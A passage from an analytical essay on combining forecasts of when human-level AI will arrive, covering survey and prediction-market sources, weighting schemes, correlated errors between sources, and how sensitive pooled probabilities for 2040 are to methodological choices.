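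OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that several independent checking programs had confirmed it within a day.

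It is debatable whether the Riemann proof meets ESPAI's definition. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That is more human input than the question allowed, but it would be strange if AI took another 24 years to do without it.

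A rough calculation shows how much the early solution should change an analyst's view of researchers' long-range forecasts. ESPAI's curve for HLMI gave a 10% chance of arrival in the first four years. Its curve for the maths problem had a slightly later 50% year, so it probably gave about a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2026. Suppose an analyst had thought it equally likely that the forecasts were sound and that they ran far too late, and that the right figure was 30% if they ran late. The early solution then raises the probability that they run late from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07) = 81%.

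That calculation is fair only if the analyst picked the maths question in advance, but people cite it because it came early. Researchers expected six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years. If the forecasts are right and each of the six had an independent 7% chance of arriving by now, there was a 35% chance that at least one would. If the forecasts run late and each had a 30% chance, that rises to 88%. For someone who would have cited whichever task arrived first, the probability that the forecasts run late is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.35) = 71%. The early arrival is still evidence against the forecasts, but weaker than the earlier calculation suggests.

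The Riemann hypothesis announcement is much weaker evidence about which source deserves more weight, because almost everyone's forecast was too late. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast was 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July, although some of those forecasts were out of date. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. LEAP's figure looks better than ESPAI's, but its panellists answered two years later and were asked about an easier event.

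Scoring rules can also differ on what counts as the event happening. Metaculus (2024) has a question about when an AI "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem. In mid-2026 it had 17 forecasters and a median of December 2035. The question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so a computer-checked proof alone wouldn't settle it.

An early proof also doesn't show that ESPAI's date for HLMI is too late by a similar number of years. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check the answer. Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, and HLMI requires both.

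### From next year's scores to the arrival of AGI

Weighting by accuracy assumes that people who forecast the next year well will also forecast the next few decades well. The evidence for this is poor. In the AI Digest survey, people who gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 scored −0.014 on average on the benchmark questions, and people with later dates scored +0.059. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and Epoch AI found that it wasn't statistically significant.

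The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* draws the bolder conclusion that the group's median HLMI date of 2030, together with benchmark forecasts that were about right, "naively" suggests that AI is on track for 2030. But the people who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates.

There is some evidence on the other side. Cotra, whom Epoch AI's staff had given a weight of 0.17, came third in the survey. Three members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting AGI early, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. But the project listed only staff who agreed to share their names, so the list may leave out some who did badly.

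The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion as the survey's averages. The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views about long-term risks. This evidence is indirect because those views concern catastrophes, not arrival dates.

The link is weak partly because a long-range forecast depends on two separate judgments: how fast AI will improve on measurable tasks, and how much improvement AGI requires. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI around 2031 and Erdil expected it to take decades. They differed largely because they disagreed about what benchmark scores mean, so next year's scores can't show which of them is right.

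Even a perfect record on short-range forecasts may justify only slightly more weight. Suppose a typical forecaster's error in the AGI date has a standard deviation of 5 years from misjudging the pace of progress and 15 years from misjudging how much progress is needed. The total variance is 25 + 225 = 250. A forecaster who always gets the pace right still has a variance of 225, so weighting by the inverse of the variance gives them only 250/225 = 1.11 times the weight of a typical forecaster.

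### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Researchers in many fields have found that a simple average of forecasts is about as accurate as a carefully weighted one. Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) reviewed some 200 studies and found this repeatedly. Economists call the result the forecast combination puzzle, because the best possible weights can't do worse than equal ones. But nobody knows the best weights, and estimates of them contain errors.

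Take two sources whose errors are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 12 years. If the first gets weight w, the variance of the pooled date is

w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 12²

This is smallest when w is 144/244, or 59%.

| Weights for the better and worse source | Typical error of the pooled date |
|---|---|
| 59% and 41% (the best possible) | 7.7 years |
| 50% and 50% | 7.8 years |
| 41% and 59% (the two mixed up) | 8.2 years |

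Getting the weights right improves the forecast by about seven weeks, but mistaking the worse source for the better one worsens it by almost three times as much. Because the sources' errors are so similar, an analyst would need about 120 settled, independent questions with forecasts from both to be reasonably sure which is better. The 2022 tournament has 38 settled questions so far, and many of them are related.

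Equal weights work poorly when one source is far worse than the other. With standard deviations of 10 and 30 years, the best weights are 90% and 10%, which give a typical error of 9.5 years, against 15.8 years for equal weights. Dropping the worse source gives an error of 10 years, which is nearly as good and doesn't require estimating the best weights.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a Metaculus tournament between AI forecasting programs and professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public did much worse than the experts and superforecasters, but there was little difference between those two groups.

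An analyst pooling AI timelines should therefore use quality mainly to decide what to leave out, such as a survey with an unclear question or a source nobody can trace. The remaining sources should start with equal weights. If there is a strong reason to prefer some of them, the evidence justifies at most about doubling their weight. In the six-survey pool, doubling the weight of ESPAI 2023 and LEAP, the only two conducted after ChatGPT's release, moves the pooled date from 2058 to 2055.

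## What if the same people or ideas stand behind several sources?

Equal weights are fair only if each source adds evidence of its own. Three of the six surveys in the pool are waves of ESPAI, which the same organisers ran with almost the same questions. The random-effects model treats them as independent and gives them a combined 51% of the weight. Counting an opinion more than once gives it too much influence on the pooled date and makes the pool look more precise than it is.

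Sources on AI timelines overlap in four main ways:

- Organisers ask the same people again.
- The same people make forecasts in several places.
- One person's work appears as several entries.
- Different people rely on the same news, arguments or models.

A cluster is a group of sources that overlap in any of these ways, or that share organisers or questions.

### What a correlated source is worth

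The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two sources tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the errors of k sources all have variance σ², and each error is the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the sources shrinks the separate parts but leaves the shared part as it was:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

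With independent sources the variance would be σ²/k, so k correlated sources are equivalent to only k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Six sources with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 6/3.5, or about 1.7. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 even a thousand sources are equivalent to fewer than two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this sort for sources with correlated errors. The result surprised people enough to prompt a follow-up article, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), which explains the intuition behind it.

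The last column of this table applies the formula to the six surveys. It shows how far their equally weighted average would typically be from the 50% year that someone with all the relevant evidence would give.

| Error correlation | Independent sources that six are worth | Most that any number can be worth | Typical error of the six-survey average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | No limit | 3.2 years |
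| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 4.1 years |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 8.4 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 15.8 years |

The six dates have a standard deviation of 7.8 years in every row. Disagreement between sources reflects only the separate parts of their errors, because a shared error moves all the dates together. If k dates have variance s², their average has variance s² × (1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ)), and ρ can't be estimated from s². The between-source variance of a random-effects model doesn't help estimate ρ either. Analysts can estimate ρ only from settled questions, or guess it from what they know about how the sources overlap.

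### The same people, asked again

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI wave in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. As a group, the 49 had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 in the first survey. In 2019 they moved that year to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

These 49 people aren't counted twice in the six-survey pool, because its 2060 date comes only from researchers whom the team first contacted in 2019. An analyst who added the 2076 figure as a seventh source would count some of the 2016 respondents twice. The 49 may also not be typical. Only 14% of the people who replied had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers with Asian degrees tend to forecast earlier dates.

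The overlap between ESPAI's own waves is harder to measure. AI Impacts presumes that some respondents remember taking an earlier wave, and thinks the move from two publication venues to six in 2023 reduced their share.

The effect of shared respondents can be calculated. Suppose two surveys have n₁ and n₂ respondents, of whom n_c took both, and r is the correlation between one person's two answers. The sampling errors of the two averages then have a correlation of

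r × n_c/√(n₁n₂)

If 300 of the 738 people in the 2022 wave also answered in 2023, and the correlation r between a person's two answers is 0.7, the correlation between the two waves' sampling errors is 0.7 × 300/√(738 × 2,778) = 0.15. This has little effect because both errors are small. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 years, the sampling error is about 0.7 years in 2022 and 0.4 in 2023. The 300 shared respondents raise the sampling error of the equally weighted average of the two waves from 0.41 to 0.44 years, a difference of about nine days.

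A bias shared by both waves does far more harm than an overlap in respondents. Suppose the wording and the choice of respondents give each wave a bias that is typically 10 years. Averaging the two waves reduces the typical error to 7.1 years if their biases are independent, but leaves it at 10 years if they have the same bias, whether or not anyone took both surveys.

The biases in ESPAI look largely shared. Grace and colleagues found the gaps between tasks and occupations and between the two answer formats in all three waves. Whatever the cause, a fourth wave with the same questions would probably reproduce them.

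Zhang's survey has its own row in the table but belongs partly in the same cluster. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe helped write the report on ESPAI's first wave before they worked on the 2019 survey. Both surveys recruited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, split respondents between the same two answer formats and fitted gamma curves to the answers. The format effect appeared again in 2019, when respondents asked for years at fixed probabilities gave an expected wait about 43% shorter than those asked for probabilities at fixed years. So the agreement among ESPAI 2016 (2061), ESPAI 2022 (2060) and Zhang's survey (2060) is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams using separate methods.

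Earlier waves can also influence later ones directly. The 2023 invitation linked to the 2016 paper's abstract, which was entirely about when AI would reach various milestones. AI Impacts discusses these links because they might have revealed that the survey would ask about risk, but they could also have shown people earlier respondents' forecasts. Seeing those forecasts could have pulled people's answers toward them, an effect called anchoring, but it can't have been very strong, since the 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

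Asking the same people twice measures change more precisely than asking two different groups. The Forecasting Research Institute can do this with the 264 LEAP panellists who rated AI's likely impact in both 2025 and 2026. Suppose two surveys each ask 264 people for a date, and the answers in each have a standard deviation of 20 years. If the surveys ask different people, the change in the average has a standard error of 1.7 years. If they ask the same people, and each person's two answers correlate at r = 0.7, the standard error falls to about 1 year, because each person's habitual optimism or pessimism cancels out. An analyst should therefore use repeated waves to estimate how fast opinion is moving, but enter only the latest one in the pool. If LEAP repeats its AGI question, the new date should replace 2050 in the table.

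### The same people in several places

Among judgment-based forecasts, Epoch AI's staff gave the highest average weight to Samotsvety, a team of eight forecasters, and the second highest to Metaculus. Together the two received 63% of the weight in that pool, even though Samotsvety chose its members for strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests.

Epoch AI's review doesn't show how many of the eight Samotsvety forecasters had also answered the Metaculus AGI question, which then had 314 forecasters. If all eight had, and gave the same answers in both places, the overlap formula gives a correlation of only 8/√(8 × 314) = 0.16. It matters more that Samotsvety's members learned to forecast in the same community as Metaculus forecasters, with the same habits and much of the same reading. Nobody has measured the correlation this creates, but it could easily be several times larger than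 0.16.

The same person can also appear in both a survey and a list of public statements. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, agreed to be named as a participant in the 2023 ESPAI wave. If an analyst also enters a public forecast by Bengio, his opinion is counted twice, but his survey answer is only one of 2,778. His entry in a short list can have hundreds of times the influence of that answer, so the analyst doesn't need to search for well-known people among the survey's participants.

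### One person's work, several entries

Cotra appears twice in Epoch AI's review. Cotra's biological anchors model gives a 50% year of 2052. Cotra's personal forecast of 2040 takes account of later evidence but comes from the same model. Karnofsky's forecast also draws on several of the models in the review.

Epoch AI pooled the models and the judgments separately, so Cotra's model and Cotra's forecast never enter the same average. The pooled models give a 27% chance of advanced AI by 2050 and the pooled judgments give 57%. A reader who takes the midpoint, 42%, would give a third of all the weight to Cotra's work, because Cotra's model has half of the weight among the models and Cotra's forecast has 17% among the judgments. That share doesn't count Karnofsky or anyone else who had used the model.

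Epoch AI treats the models roughly as starting points for an opinion, and the judgments as the opinions people reach after considering the models and everything else. That is a good reason not to combine the two groups, because averaging them would count the models twice.

Removing each duplicate and recalculating shows how much it matters, using Epoch AI's average weights and published probabilities:

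| What enters the pool | Probability of advanced AI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| All five judgments | 57% |
| Without Cotra's forecast | 57% |
| Without Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts | 59% |
| All five models | 29% |
| Without biological anchors | 11% |

(Epoch AI's fitted curves give 27% for all five models.)

The duplicates barely change the pooled judgments, because the other judgments give similar probabilities. They do make the agreement look more independent than it is. The biological anchors model's 47%, Cotra's 60% and Karnofsky's 44% look like three separate analyses giving advanced AI a roughly even chance by 2050, but a single flaw in the model could affect all three. The same flaw may also affect Samotsvety's forecast. Epoch AI notes that the team's dates moved much earlier after September 2022, largely because its members relied more on models of this type, which forecast AI from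 trends in computing and algorithms, and less on historical base rates.

Duplicates also arise when a report repeats someone else's figures. Dilmegani describes an August 2025 report from MIT as giving a 50% chance of several AI milestones by 2028, and as projecting that machines could surpass people at all economically valuable tasks by around 2047. Both figures match the abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper. The MIT report was combining existing forecasts, so it almost certainly took them from ESPAI. An analyst who entered it as a 2025 source would be counting a survey from October 2023 again under a newer date. Any other figure of 2047 for "all tasks" may also come from ESPAI.

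### The same news

Forecasters who have never met can make the same mistake if they read the same things. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) shows this unusually clearly because panellists wrote down their reasons. They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030.

People who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would need about a year to a year and a half. Many of them also cited the same gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the same benchmark scores. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. If fifty panellists raised their forecasts because of what Hassabis said, their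 increases add only one piece of evidence to the panel's average.

Shared evidence can still be good evidence, because the head of a lab may know about work that outsiders haven't seen. But some LEAP panellists listen to Hassabis, so an analyst shouldn't treat LEAP and his own AGI forecast as fully independent sources. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines how to combine experts' opinions when the experts share information, and finds that the overlap can have surprising effects.

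Deference creates the same problem more directly. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to disclose where their dates come from. Its examples include someone who spent half an hour entering their own numbers into the biological anchors model, and someone who adopts Cotra's dates because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most.

Suppose ten people each form their own view of the AGI date, then report the midpoint between that view and Cotra's date. The average of their reports gives Cotra's date half the weight, although Cotra isn't one of the ten. If all eleven original views are independent and equally uncertain, the correlation between any two reported dates is 0.5. By the formula above, the ten reports are then worth about 1.8 independent ones.

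To avoid what they call "deference cascades", a commenter on *broad timelines* reports probabilities somewhat closer to their own view than to the view they hold after taking other people's opinions into account. They add that the two are hard to separate, because their own view comes from talking to many people. People's own views are more useful for pooling, because an average of adjusted views counts the most admired forecasters repeatedly, even though each adjusted view is probably more accurate on its own.

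### Correcting the weights

The simplest remedy is to keep one entry per cluster. Keeping only the latest ESPAI wave reduces the six surveys to four. In a random-effects model, this moves the pooled 50% year from 2057 to 2055 and cuts ESPAI's share of the weight from 51% to 26%. With the more cautious of the earlier confidence intervals, the range widens from 2048–2069 to 2043–2075 because the estimate now rests on fewer sources.

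The result depends on what the analyst keeps:

| Treatment of ESPAI's three waves | ESPAI's share of the weight | Pooled 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent surveys | 51% | 2057 |
| Three surveys with a correlation of 0.5 | 33% | 2057 |
| One entry, the average of the waves | 25% | 2058 |
| One entry, the latest wave | 26% | 2055 |
| One entry, the latest wave, which also stands for Zhang's survey | 33% | 2054 |

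For forecasts, ESPAI's latest wave is a better choice than the average of all three, for the same reason that one keeps a person's latest statement. Averaging gives the two older waves two thirds of ESPAI's influence, which moves the date later. Averaging is reasonable for a clinical trial that reports the same outcome in several ways, though it loses information, according to *robumeta* (2015), a guide to software for dependent results.

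A multilevel model keeps every result and estimates the dependence from the data. It splits the disagreement between sources into two parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + wᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the result of survey i in cluster j, uⱼ is the deviation shared by the whole cluster, wᵢⱼ is the survey's own deviation, and eᵢⱼ is its sampling error. Each additional survey in a cluster gets less weight as the variance of uⱼ grows relative to that of wᵢⱼ.

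This works well with many clusters, but it fails badly here. ESPAI is the only cluster with more than one survey, and its waves put the 50% year 35, 34 and 21 years after 2026. Because opinion jumped between 2022 and 2023, the variance between those three results on the logarithmic scale is 0.082, larger than the 0.068 between all six surveys. The model would therefore estimate that the variance of uⱼ is zero and treat the waves as independent. The estimate can't reflect the waves' shared wording and recruitment, since there are too few other surveys to compare them with.

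Robust variance estimation takes a different approach. Hedges, Tipton and Johnson proposed it in 2010, and according to *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024), it doesn't require the analyst to know how the results are correlated. The analyst first calculates the pooled average as if the results were independent, then corrects its standard error. *Meta-Analysis Without Normality* (2026) uses the same two-step approach in a newer model. For a simple average, the basic version of the correction is

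variance = Σⱼ(Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ)²/(Σwᵢ)²

where wᵢ is now the weight of survey i and eᵢ its distance from the pooled average. The inner sum adds up the surveys in one cluster before squaring. If the surveys in a cluster all miss the average in the same direction, the sum is large, and so is the standard error.

The correction for overlapping evidence should make the six surveys look less precise, but it makes them look almost twice as precise. The standard error falls from 0.130 to 0.072, and the 95% confidence interval shrinks from 2050–2066 to 2053–2061. This happens because the 2016 and 2022 waves give later dates than the average and the 2023 wave gives an earlier one, so their contributions of 1.28, 1.01 and −3.85 partly cancel, leaving −1.56.

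Robust variance estimation needs many clusters, so that chance cancellations in some of them balance out, and here there are only four. Welz, Viechtbauer and Pauly (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Estimators for Bivariate Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression*, warn that even the best robust estimators can give too many false positives when there are few studies, and propose two new ones to reduce the problem. *robumeta* also includes a version adjusted for small samples, but no adjustment can do much with four clusters. Robust variance estimation also doesn't change the pooled date, and ESPAI would still have half of the weight.

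The most thorough remedy is to write down every source's variance and every pair's correlation, and calculate the weights that minimise the variance of the average. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model of this type for whole distributions. For two sources, where A is the more accurate, the best weight for B is

(σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B)/(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

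B's weight becomes negative when ρ is larger than σ_A/σ_B. Suppose A's typical error is 10 years, B's is 20, and ρ is 0.8. Then B's weight is −60/180, or about −33%, and A's is about 133%. If A's date is 2050 and B's is 2060, the pooled date is about 2047, earlier than both.

The best estimate can lie outside the two sources' dates because the sources tend to miss in the same direction, and B usually misses by more. If B's date is ten years later than A's, the shared error has probably pushed both dates too late, so the best estimate is earlier than A's. If the correlation between their errors really is 0.8, the pooled date has a typical error of 8.9 years, compared with 10 for A alone.

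But if the correlation is 0.4, the same weights give a typical error of 12.3 years, and ignoring B would have given a smaller error. Nobody can tell whether the correlation between two AI surveys is 0.4 or 0.8, because neither survey has a record of long-range forecasts whose outcomes are known. An analyst who uses this method should therefore not allow negative weights.

For AI timelines, the best of these remedies is to use one entry per cluster. It doesn't require estimating a correlation, and readers can see what the analyst left out. The four remaining surveys still aren't independent, because their respondents belong to overlapping communities and read much of the same news. If their errors were independent, the range within one standard error of 2055 would be 2051 to 2060, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would be 2046 to 2067. The 0.5 is a guess, so the analyst should publish it with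 the range and show how other values would change the range.

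## How far does the answer move when the method changes?

The pools so far have mostly averaged the years by which sources give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. Methods are easier to compare using probabilities for a single date, because every source can supply one, so we can pool forecasting platforms with surveys. The comparison here uses the probability that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2040. The sources define human-level AI differently, so the result is approximate, but it shows which choices matter.

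### Six probabilities for 2040

ESPAI's curve for HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, so linear interpolation gives 37% for 2040 (20% + 30% × 9/16). The curve for FAOL rises from 10% in 2037 to 20% in 2051, which gives 12% for 2040. The pool starts with the HLMI figure of 37%.

LEAP's experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100. Linear interpolation between those points gives 27% by 2040. Multiplying by the 80% chance they gave to arrival before 2100 removes the condition and leaves 22%. For the superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute published only the median year, 2047, and the same 80% chance of arrival before 2100. The experts' 25% and 50% points are 13 and 24 years after 2026, and the superforecasters' 50% point is 21 years after. If the superforecasters' answers spread out in proportion to the experts', their 25% point is 13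 × 21/24 = 11.4 years after 2026. The same interpolation and multiplication then give a 25% chance by 2040.

The other three sources need a guess about the shape of the curve after its last published point. One reasonable guess is that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so that

P = Φ(0.674 × ln(t/m)/ln(r))

Here t is the number of years until the end of 2040, m is the number of years until the 50% point, and r is the larger of m and the number of years until one of the quartiles, divided by the smaller. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and 0.674 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and a quartile.

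The Metaculus forecast fits this shape well. In mid-2026 its lower quartile, median and upper quartile were about 1.7, 4.4 and 10.3 years away, each roughly two and a half times the one before. With t = 14.5, the formula gives Φ(0.674 × 1.19/0.85) = 83%. The AI safety leaders typically gave AGI a 25% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2033, 4 and 7 years after they answered, so the formula gives Φ(0.674 × 0.69/0.56) = 80% for them.

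Manifold is harder, because three sets of traders on the same platform seem to disagree completely:

- Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2032?* belongs to a series with one market per year. In 2025 the prices were 61% for AGI before 2030 and 80% for AGI before 2040. They also fell twice along the way, for example from 69% for "before 2032" to 68% for "before 2033", which no real cumulative curve can do.
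- The Information reported that Manifold traders thought it was a coin flip whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. The report seems to date from late 2025.
- Manifold's *AGI When?*, with about 1,100 traders, had an expected year of 2046 in May 2026. The last year on offer is 2049, which stands for 2049 or later. A mean of 2046 therefore leaves at most a (2049 − 2046)/(2049 − 2040) = 33% chance of arrival by 2040.

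The 2046 figure may have little to do with AI's abilities. The market settles when an AI can pass a demanding Turing test, and traders in the comments doubted that anyone had planned such a test or would train an AI to lie well enough to pass it. Dilmegani's August list also gave 2034 for what looks like the same market. The pool uses the 50% point because it falls between 2034 and 2046. That point is 10.5 years away, and with the ratio borrowed from Metaculus, the formula gives 61%.

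### Four sets of weights and two pooling rules

The six sources form four clusters. ESPAI and the safety leaders each form their own. LEAP's two groups form one cluster because they answered the same question in the same weeks. Metaculus and Manifold form another because Manifold hosts a copy of the Metaculus question and its traders cite the Metaculus forecast to each other.

The headcount weights use the 1,714 people who answered ESPAI's HLMI question, the 205 LEAP experts, the panel's 60 superforecasters, 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, 1,100 Manifold traders and 59 safety leaders. The quality weights give each cluster equal weight, then double LEAP's because it is the only source with published recruitment criteria, a precise question and answers collected in 2026.

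| Source | Probability by end of 2040 | Headcount weight | Equal per source | Equal per cluster | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | 37% | 34.0% | 16.7% | 25% | 20% |
| LEAP experts | 22% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 20% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 25% | 1.2% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Metaculus | 83% | 37.7% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Manifold | 61% | 21.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 10% |
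| AI safety leaders | 80% | 1.2% | 16.7% | 25% | 20% |
| **Linear pool** | | **59%** | **51%** | **53%** | **47%** |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | | **61%** | **52%** | **54%** | **48%** |

The linear pool with equal clusters is the sum of each probability multiplied by its weight: 9.25 + 2.75 + 3.125 + 10.375 + 7.625 + 20 = 53.1%. The other rule takes the weighted geometric mean of the six odds (0.59, 0.28, 0.33, 4.88, 1.56 and 4.00), which is 1.19, or a probability of 1.19/2.19 = 54%.

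The two rules differ by at most about two percentage points here. None of the six probabilities is close to 0% or 100%, and they lie fairly evenly on both sides of 50%, so the extra weight that using odds gives extreme forecasts mostly cancels out, though it wouldn't for a question about 2028.

The probabilities also fall into two groups, three between 22% and 37% and three between 61% and 83%, and none is near the pooled 53%.

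### Leaving sources out

Removing one cluster at a time changes the answer much more than changing the pooling rule:

| Cluster left out | Headcount, linear | Equal per cluster, linear | Equal per cluster, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 53% | 54% |
| ESPAI | 71% | 59% | 60% |
| LEAP | 61% | 63% | 65% |
| Metaculus and Manifold | 36% | 47% | 47% |
| AI safety leaders | 59% | 44% | 44% |

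Under headcount weights, the result depends mostly on the platforms and drops by 23 points without them. Removing the 59 safety leaders makes no difference under those weights, but with equal clusters they have a quarter of the weight, and removing them lowers the result by nine points. The weakest part of the equal-cluster pool is that it gives 59 people who chose to attend one meeting the same weight as 1,714 researchers.

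Excluding everything older than two years removes only ESPAI, so the second row gives the result. Stricter limits raise the answer. A one-year limit also removes the Manifold figure, leaving LEAP, Metaculus and the safety leaders, with a pooled answer of 62%. A six-month limit leaves only Metaculus, at 83%.

A two-year age limit for forecasts seems better than a six-month one, which would leave only a single website's forecast in the pool. The case for a stricter limit is that forecasts of AI can go out of date within weeks. In the April to May 2026 wave, LEAP's experts also forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

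### Changing the inputs

Each of the six probabilities depends on earlier choices. The choice with the largest effect is which of ESPAI's two questions to use. Replacing the 37% with the 12% from the FAOL question lowers the equal-cluster pool from 53% to 47%, and using the average of the two gives 50%. Under headcount weights, the pooled probability stays at about 60% because only 774 people answered the FAOL question, so ESPAI loses weight as its forecast gets later.

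ESPAI's answer formats matter almost as much. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 50% year was 2040, so that half of the sample would enter the pool at 50%. For the fixed-years format, Adamczewski lists mean answers of 18.3% within 10 years and 34.7% within 20. A straight line between them gives 30% for 2040, which is 17 years after the survey. The pool is 56% with the first figure and 51% with the second. (The two formats average 40%, so the 37% from the straight line is probably a little low.)

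The Metaculus forecast changes quickly but has limited influence on this pool. In late October 2025, the middle half of the forecast on *When will the first general AI system be devised* ran from October 2028 to June 2045, with a median of June 2033. The formula converts that to a 69% chance by the end of 2040, compared with 83% eight months later. Metaculus has a weight of 0.125 in the equal-cluster pool, so this 14-point change moves the pool by less than two points. By late 2026 the median had moved again, from November 2030 to April 2030. If the spread stayed the same, this would raise the Metaculus figure to 87% and the pool by half a point.

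The choice of clusters also affects the answer. The safety leaders could reasonably be grouped with Metaculus and Manifold, since 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus forecasters are also unusually interested in AI. With three clusters instead of four, the pooled estimate falls from 53% to 45%.

This table ranks the choices by how much each one moves the equal-cluster linear pool when everything else stays the same:

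| Choice | Lowest result | Highest result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cluster to leave out, if any | 44% | 63% | 19 |
| Headcount, equal or quality weights | 47% | 59% | 12 |
| Safety leaders as their own cluster, or with the platforms | 45% | 53% | 8 |
| ESPAI's HLMI or FAOL question | 47% | 53% | 6 |
| Which Manifold market | 50% | 56% | 6 |
| Whether to drop sources older than two years | 53% | 59% | 5 |
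| Which ESPAI answer format | 51% | 56% | 5 |
| Narrow or wide curve for the safety leaders | 51% | 53% | 2 |
| Whether to remove LEAP's condition | 53% | 55% | 2 |
| Linear pool or geometric mean of odds | 53% | 54% | 1 |

The choice of whom to include and how much weight to give them changes the answer far more than the choice of formula. An analyst could also have doubled the weight on the safety leaders instead of LEAP, which gives 59%, so the choice of which cluster to double can move the answer by 11 points.

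Small, defensible choices also add up. An analyst who uses ESPAI's FAOL question, groups the safety leaders with the platforms, gives them the wider curve, picks the Manifold market with the lowest probability and doubles LEAP's weight gets 30%. One who drops ESPAI because of its age, weights by headcount and uses the 2025 Manifold series gets 77%.

Earlier calculations gave a similar order. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* turned three of the sources behind Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI into probability curves. A survey of AI experts gave a 41% probability by 2060, the biological anchors model gave 40%, and a model based on how long researchers have tried without success gave 11%. Switching to another family of curves changed each probability by only one percentage point. However, it moved one of the combined forecasts from 27% to 41%, so an analyst should still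 try more than one family of curves after pooling.

Atkinson reworked Epoch AI's January 2023 pool of judgments by adding one forecast and fitting a gamma curve to each source before combining the odds. The results changed only slightly. The probability of advanced AI by 2050 rose from 57% to 59%, and the year by which it is 50% likely moved from 2045 to 2043.

### How dashboards and reviews present the forecasts

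Most public summaries either avoid the problem by not pooling forecasts or pool them without giving the weights. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists separate forecasts by date, including an 84% chance of AGI before 2046 and others for events such as AI replacing doctors. AIMultiple's graph combines sources by an unstated rule.

A dashboard that averaged the two platforms would show 72% for 2040, 19 points above the four-cluster pool. The average would appear to combine two separate sources, but both platforms draw on much the same crowd.

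Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* shows how an open version could work, although it measures how prepared society would be if AGI arrived in 2030, not when AGI will arrive. Participants at a November 2024 workshop proposed questions they would ask an oracle, and the organisers cut these down to eight. The page shows the index's current value, its weekly change, its questions and their weights, and Metaculus asks readers whether the weights look wrong. Nothing comparable seems to exist for arrival dates.

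80,000 Hours sets five groups side by side, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and gives the year by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI:

| Group | When they answered | 25% year |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
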